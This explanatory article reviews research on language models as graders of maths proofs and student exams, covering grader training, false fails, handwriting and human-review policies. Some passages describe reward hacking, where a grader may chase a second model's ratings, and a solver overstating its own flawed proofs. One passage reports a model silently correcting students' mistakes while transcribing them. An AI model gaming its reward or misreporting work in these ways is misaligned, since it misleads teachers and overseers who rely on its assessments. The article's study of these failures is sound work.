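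A team member with long experience of marking AI proofs also read a sample of the solutions and found no clear sign of reward hacking. Gemini's marks were usually close to the team member's or slightly generous. The one large discrepancy was on Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, where the proof had an algebraic error and too many gaps.

### Training the grader as the solver improves

Kenton and colleagues kept their grader fixed while the solver improved. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained the two in turn, so the grader could learn from proofs that were hard for it to judge. They began with AI-written proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The grader wrote a report on each proof and gave its own score, earning a larger reward the closer this score was to the experts'.

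But a grader can give a flawed proof the right score for the wrong reason. Shao and colleagues therefore used experts' ratings of the grader's reports to train a second model, which checks whether the errors in a report are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the grader's reward by this model's rating. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 and the grader gives it 0.5 because of an error that isn't there. The report would earn the full reward without the second model, but earns nothing if that model rates it 0.

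The average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the ratings came from a second model, and the grader had been trained to get high ratings from that same model. Some of the increase could therefore be reward hacking, and experts' ratings of the new reports would be a better test.

The solver has to assess its own proof too. Without training for this, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws. Its reward, leaving out a check of the format, is

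$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the solver's own score, and $m$ is the rating of the solver's self-assessment. If the proof deserves 0, a solver that scores it 0 and explains the faults well earns 0.24, while one that scores it as perfect earns nothing. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

As the solver improved, experts would have had to score increasingly hard proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the scoring by having the grader write many reports on each proof and the second model check every reported fault. A proof gets a low score if the second model confirms enough reports with that score, and a 1 if it confirms no faults. These scores replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that they agreed well with experts' judgements. But if every report misses an error,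 the proof gets a 1 and the grader learns to accept that error.

For contest problems, the final model starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 reports on each. It revises the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passes all 64 checks. Experts confirmed complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam. All 20 had passed every check. On the other problems, the model usually identified real faults in its proofs, whereas the Huang and Yang pipeline had accepted wrong solutions to most of the advanced problems.

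Even after twenty correct passes, the true error rate could be as high as about 14%. Dang and colleagues estimate that the search could cost more than $3,000 per problem if it used its full allowance.

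## When graders reject correct work

A strict grader often works best in a revision loop, because the solver can try again if the grader fails a correct solution. A student hands in an exam only once, so they lose marks for correct work unless someone notices the grader's mistake. The strict GIMO prompt fails many correct proofs in order to keep out wrong ones. A mathematician checking a new theorem might accept that, but a class of students probably wouldn't.

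### Why graders take marks off sound work

*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3-mini with teaching assistants on a proof problem from an undergraduate computer science course. The problem had five parts, each building on the ones before. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and the model each graded the same 30 submissions. The two assistants chose the same quality level 87% of the time, while the model matched one of them 67% of the time and the other 63%. On the last part, the assistants agreed on 93% of submissions, but the model matched each of them on only 33%.

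The model often found real mistakes but treated minor ones as major. It also took marks off when students skipped steps the course allowed them to skip, or used a different approach from the instructor's. Hsu, Tang and Yen reported in *MathEDU* (2025) that GPT-3.5 also tended to fail correct answers with missing steps. The instructions are partly at fault, because a grader can't allow for the steps a course lets students skip unless the instructions list them.

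Graders can compare an answer too literally with the reference even when the marking scheme allows variations. For one question in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026), students had to give two vectors whose sign depends on the convention, so the scheme accepted either sign. GPT-5.1 sometimes rejected the reversed vector. On that question it withheld 12% of the rubric items that the human grader had ticked, compared with 1% for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Models in the study also failed some students who had rounded a fraction to a decimal.

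Grading errors are worse when the reference solution is wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave graders deliberately false reference solutions to physics questions. Models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 then gave some correct answers almost no marks. They still ranked the students reasonably well, so a teacher who looked only at the ranking could miss the problem.

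A grader may also penalise later steps for an earlier error. Suppose an exam asks for the determinant of a matrix in terms of $b$, and then for the values of $b$ that make the matrix invertible. The determinant is $2b+18$, so $b$ can be anything except −9. A student who makes a sign error and gets $2b-18$ will exclude 9 instead. The conclusion is wrong, but it follows from the student's determinant, and many teachers would give full marks for the second part.

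In *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025) tested GPT-5 as a grader on an ETH Zurich calculus exam. One strong student made a sign error and then continued correctly. The teaching assistant gave the student 2 points and GPT-5 gave 1. The researchers report that GPT-5 was generally unable to give credit for correct work that followed an earlier error.

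Ma and colleagues saw a similar problem in ProofGrader, their o3-based grader. When a solver mislabelled one point in a geometry proof, the grader treated every later claim about angles and lines as unjustified. It sometimes penalised one flaw twice, first by withholding points for the affected steps and then by deducting more for a "major error". It also marked down correct proofs because the solver had first tried and abandoned another approach.

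### One equation solved in different ways

Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested whether graders recognise valid but unfamiliar steps. One of their equations is $4x+7=2x-5$. The usual method is to subtract $2x$, then subtract 7, then halve:

$$2x+7=-5, \qquad 2x=-12, \qquad x=-6$$

A solver could also start by doubling both sides:

$$8x+14=4x-10, \qquad 4x=-24, \qquad x=-6$$

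Doubling gains nothing here, but it is valid, because halving both sides would bring back the original equation.

Squaring both sides of $4x+7=2x-5$ gives $16x^2+56x+49=4x^2-20x+25$, which simplifies to $(3x+1)(x+6)=0$, so $x$ is either $-1/3$ or $-6$. Substituting $x=-6$ into the original equation makes both sides $-17$, but $x=-1/3$ fails because it makes them $17/3$ and $-17/3$. The solution is valid if the solver checks both values and drops the false one. A grader has to recognise that squaring both sides requires this check, unlike doubling them, and that neither step is a mistake just because a textbook would solve the equation differently.

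The researchers wrote 1,080 solutions with usual steps and 1,080 with unusual ones. In each set, a third were correct, a third contained an error that led to a wrong answer, and a third contained an error but ended with the right answer. Three open models judged whether the final answer was correct and whether every step was valid, and named the first wrong step. The table gives their accuracy with usual steps, then with unusual ones.

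| Grader | Final answer | Validity of the steps | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98% → 76% | 98% → 54% | 98% → 24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84% → 72% | 86% → 53% | 86% → 14% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 96% → 68% | 96% → 63% | 96% → 20% |

On solutions with unusual steps, all three models scored lower at judging whether a solution was valid than a grader that called every solution invalid, which would have scored 67%. They also scored lower at finding the first error than a grader that never reported an error, which would have scored 33%.

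The models rejected 76% to 85% of the correct solutions with unusual steps, compared with 2% to 8% of those with usual steps. This helps explain why they were so bad at finding the first error. If a grader marks the harmless doubling as the first error, it misses any real error further down. GPT-OSS-20B rejected 72% of the flawed solutions with unusual steps but identified the right step in only 24%.

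Mazdarani and Toxtli then trained the models on similar equations. One version learned from labelled solutions, and another from fewer solutions with explanations improved by Gemini 3 Flash. The results below are for unusual steps.

| Grader | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, untrained | 24% | 72% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, explanations | 95% | 68% | 59% |
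| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 16% | 71% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B, explanations | 86% | 20% | 37% |
| Qwen3-14B, labels and a vote of seven | 73% | 90% | 82% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, untrained | 15% | 88% | 20% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, labels | 98% | 43% | 34% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, explanations | 94% | 98% | 94% |

Explanations worked very well for Phi-4-Reasoning, but they made Qwen3-14B accept almost everything. Training GPT-OSS-20B this way also lowered its accuracy on the first error from 98% to 86% when it used the usual method.

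Majority voting without training made GPT-OSS-20B worse at judging whether a solution was valid. Its accuracy fell from 54% to 31% when the researchers took the majority of seven judgements per solution. They held a separate vote on each question about a solution, which led to contradictions. In the combined verdicts, 81% of the correct solutions with unusual steps were marked invalid, yet no wrong step was reported in 96% of them.

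These rates don't measure how often graders reject students' correct work in practice, because few students double an equation unnecessarily. The three models are also small. The training solutions used the same kinds of unusual step as the test, so Phi-4-Reasoning may have learned to accept those steps without learning to check unfamiliar ones.

### Reading handwriting

*Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (Nath, Bathina and colleagues, 2025) introduced FERMAT, a test of how well models read and judge handwritten solutions. The researchers altered solutions to school problems, usually by planting an error, and had 43 people copy the results by hand, which gave 2,244 photographed solutions. Of these, 340 had only a harmless change, such as a renamed variable or a skipped inessential step, so a good grader should pass them.

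The highest balanced accuracy at detecting errors was only 0.67, which Gemini 1.5 Pro reached by transcribing the page before judging it. Four models also tried to locate the errors, with 39–44% accuracy from photographs and 59–66% from typed text. Images of printed solutions helped much less than typed text, so messy handwriting was only part of the difficulty. These models date from 2024, and the people who copied out the solutions were not students working under time pressure.

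Newer models read students' work much better. Levine and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on photographs of real students' work from two university courses. It agreed with the instructors on 89% to 99% of rubric items, depending on the question, and misreading caused 87% of the disagreements. The model wrongly awarded 2.5 items for each one it wrongly withheld. When a photograph was blurry or sideways, it sometimes "read" a correct answer that the student hadn't written.

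Unreported repairs can also happen before grading starts. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini sometimes corrected students' mistakes while transcribing their work. Instructing it not to do this reduced the corrections to under 2% of the samples. Misreading also caused correct work to be marked wrong, especially in the separate box for the final answer, where, unlike in the working, the model had no surrounding lines to help it make out an unclear symbol.

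### Students' solutions and models' solutions

Most tests of graders use solutions written by models. To find out whether the results carry over to students, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, gave four graders 224 solutions from high-school exams and 224 that language models wrote for the same 14 problems. The graders had a reference solution and a marking scheme. The table shows how often their marks matched the experts' marks exactly, and how often they were at least two points off.

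| Grader | Same mark, students | Same mark, models | Two or more off, students | Two or more off, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second human marked 50 of the students' solutions, gave the same mark as the first on 82% of them, and never differed by two points. Unclear marking rules therefore don't explain the model graders' poor results.

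Mao and colleagues think students' mistakes are harder to grade because they are more varied. The next step was also much harder for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict in students' faulty working than in models' faulty working. Grading may also have been harder because details were lost when the researchers transcribed the students' handwriting and translated it into English, although they checked the transcriptions. The model-written solutions needed neither step.

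Mao and colleagues reviewed the 64 cases in which Gemini 3 Pro's mark was at least two points off and found none in which it had failed to recognise a valid method. The most common disagreement, in 26 cases, was over how heavily to penalise a mistake, and in these cases Gemini often gave too much credit for later work. One student wrote $2\sin 2x$ in place of $2\sin x\cos x$, which equals $\sin 2x$, and used the wrong function for the rest of the problem. Gemini identified the mistake but still gave 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave 2.

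GPT-5 gave too little credit for later steps in the ETH exam, and Gemini gave too much. Teachers also differ on this, so an exam's marking scheme should specify how much credit a step earns when it follows correctly from a wrong result. A general instruction to the grader may not be enough. When Mao and colleagues told Gemini to follow the student's reasoning before marking, the share of marks at least two points off rose from 28.7% to 33.9%. Asking it to verify the work first had a similar effect. After 72 badly marked solutions were rewritten more tidily, the marks for 89% of them were still at least two points off.

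Average AI marks were also higher than human marks in one study and lower in another. At ETH, GPT-5's total was about half a point higher than the assistants' (7.89 against 7.35). In Yu and colleagues' study of calculus quizzes at UC Irvine, the AI marks were 0.40 points lower per question.

### Two policies for the same exam

Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tested how much the grading policy matters. They had six models mark about 28 scripts from a seven-question undergraduate exam in discrete mathematics. The strict policy required explicit evidence and complete justification. After noticing that it was sometimes too harsh, they added a liberal policy, which gave credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation. The table shows the average gap between the models' total marks and the human totals, which spanned about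 30 points.

| Grader | Strict policy | Liberal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.5 | 8.2 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 14.7 | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 16.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 | 13.8 |

The liberal policy helped every model, but an error of 8 points is still large enough to change a student's grade. On single questions, even the best graders gave the exact human mark only 22% of the time. The liberal policy made Gemini 3.1 Pro worse at ranking the students, with the correlation between its totals and the human totals falling from 0.58 to 0.34.

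Sapkota and Murshed don't report how often marks were too low or too high, but their figures suggest that ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking's errors under the strict policy were mostly in one direction. It was off by 2.29 points per question, or 16.0 over seven questions, and its totals were off by the same amount. If it had marked some of a student's answers too high and others too low, the errors would have partly cancelled in the total. They barely did, which fits the researchers' remark that the strict policy was too harsh. The figures for totals may be unreliable, though, because Claude Sonnet 4.6's average error on totals is larger than its errors on single questions could add up to.

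A stricter prompt can do more harm to smaller models. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, added a short "strict grader" instruction to the prompts of 17 open models marking two computer science exams. The instruction moved 14 of them far from the human marks, and three of those stopped grading altogether. Training on about 3,900 graded answers from the two exams almost removed this sensitivity in five small models and made them as good as a human grader or better. It isn't yet known whether these gains would hold on an exam they hadn't trained on.

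### Which answers a person should check

Sapkota and Murshed propose that a model compare similar answers across students and send inconsistent or uncertain marks to the instructor. They didn't test this, so they have no count of how many cases the instructor would have to review.

Kortemeyer and colleagues did measure the workload. They used a standard model from educational testing to estimate the chance that student $i$ earns point $j$:

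$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the student's ability, $b_j$ is the point's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the point separates strong students from weak ones. The answer goes to a person if GPT-5's mark is far from $p_{ij}$, for example when a student with a 90% chance of earning a point gets 0.

When the researchers allowed a gap of up to 0.3, people had to check 19% of the marks. GPT-5's accepted marks explained about 89% of the variation in the assistants' marks, up from 85% with no filter. When the researchers lowered the limit to 0.2 and also sent every mark near zero to a person, the figure rose to 95%, but people had to check about 70% of the marks.

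The looser rule could treat weak students unfairly. The strong student with the sign error got a second look because losing the points was unexpected. If a weak student made the same error, a zero would look normal and nobody would check it. The system also estimates ability from GPT-5's own marks, so if GPT-5 misreads a student's handwriting throughout the exam, the student looks weak and the wrong fail marks look expected. Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, that all 11 models they tested were worse at describing the handwritten work of students who needed more help.

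Having a person check every failed answer can catch correct work that the grader rejected, and it is efficient when most answers are correct. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the grader misjudges 10% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It fails 260 answers, of which 80 are correct, and passes 740, of which 20 are wrong. Checking only the 260 fails can find 80 of the 100 mistakes. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a filter of this kind because earlier studies had found more false fails than false passes.

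Yu and colleagues used a narrower test, flagging student work that had a correct final answer but less than full marks. They also graded each solution with a flexible marking scheme and a fixed one, then kept the higher mark. This brought the marks closer to the assistants'. Because keeping the higher mark can only raise marks, it suits a grader that marks too low but would make a generous one less accurate.

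### How strict a grader should be

For an individual student, a false fail in an exam deserves more weight than a false pass, because the student may lose a place on a course. False passes still matter, especially in subjects where later courses depend on the material, and students are unlikely to report them. A sensible arrangement is to use a moderately lenient grader, have a person check every fail, and check a random sample of passes.

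In a benchmark, the right balance between failing correct solutions and passing wrong ones depends on how many solutions are correct. Suppose a grader fails 10% of correct solutions and passes 5% of wrong ones. A solver that gets 90% right would score 81.5%, and nearly all of the error would come from correct solutions being failed. A solver that gets 2% right would score 6.7%, more than three times its true score. Benchmark makers therefore need stricter graders for harder problems. They also need the error rates to be similar for every solver, because a grader that fails more correct solutions when the method is unusual would lower the score of any model that uses such methods.

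False passes matter most for a proof that other people will build on. If a grader rejects a correct proof, the mathematician can answer the objection, as long as the grader points to a specific step.

### Evidence for grading students without review

Levine and colleagues consider Gemini 3 Flash already accurate enough for practice problems, as long as students know that its feedback may be wrong. Using a grader for exams requires much stronger evidence of accuracy. At least two people should mark a random sample of scripts without seeing the grader's marks or each other's. The grader should differ from each person no more than the people differ from each other, both on average and in how often it makes large errors. The graders in RealMath-Eval fall far short of this standard.

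High agreement with a single examiner doesn't show that a model grades better than humans. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.727 with the examiner, while pairs of human markers averaged 0.551. The model may have learned that examiner's habits from the training data, so a fairer test would compare it with markers whose work it had never seen.

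The sample also has to be large enough to reveal rare errors. If 300 randomly chosen scripts contain no serious grading mistake, the true error rate is probably below 1%. A school would need similar evidence for students with poor handwriting, low marks or unusual methods, because a low average error rate could hide a high one in these groups. It would also have to repeat the test after changing the model, the prompt or the type of exam. Students would still need a way to have a person re-mark their work, since even a 1% error rate means about five seriously wrong results in a course of 500.
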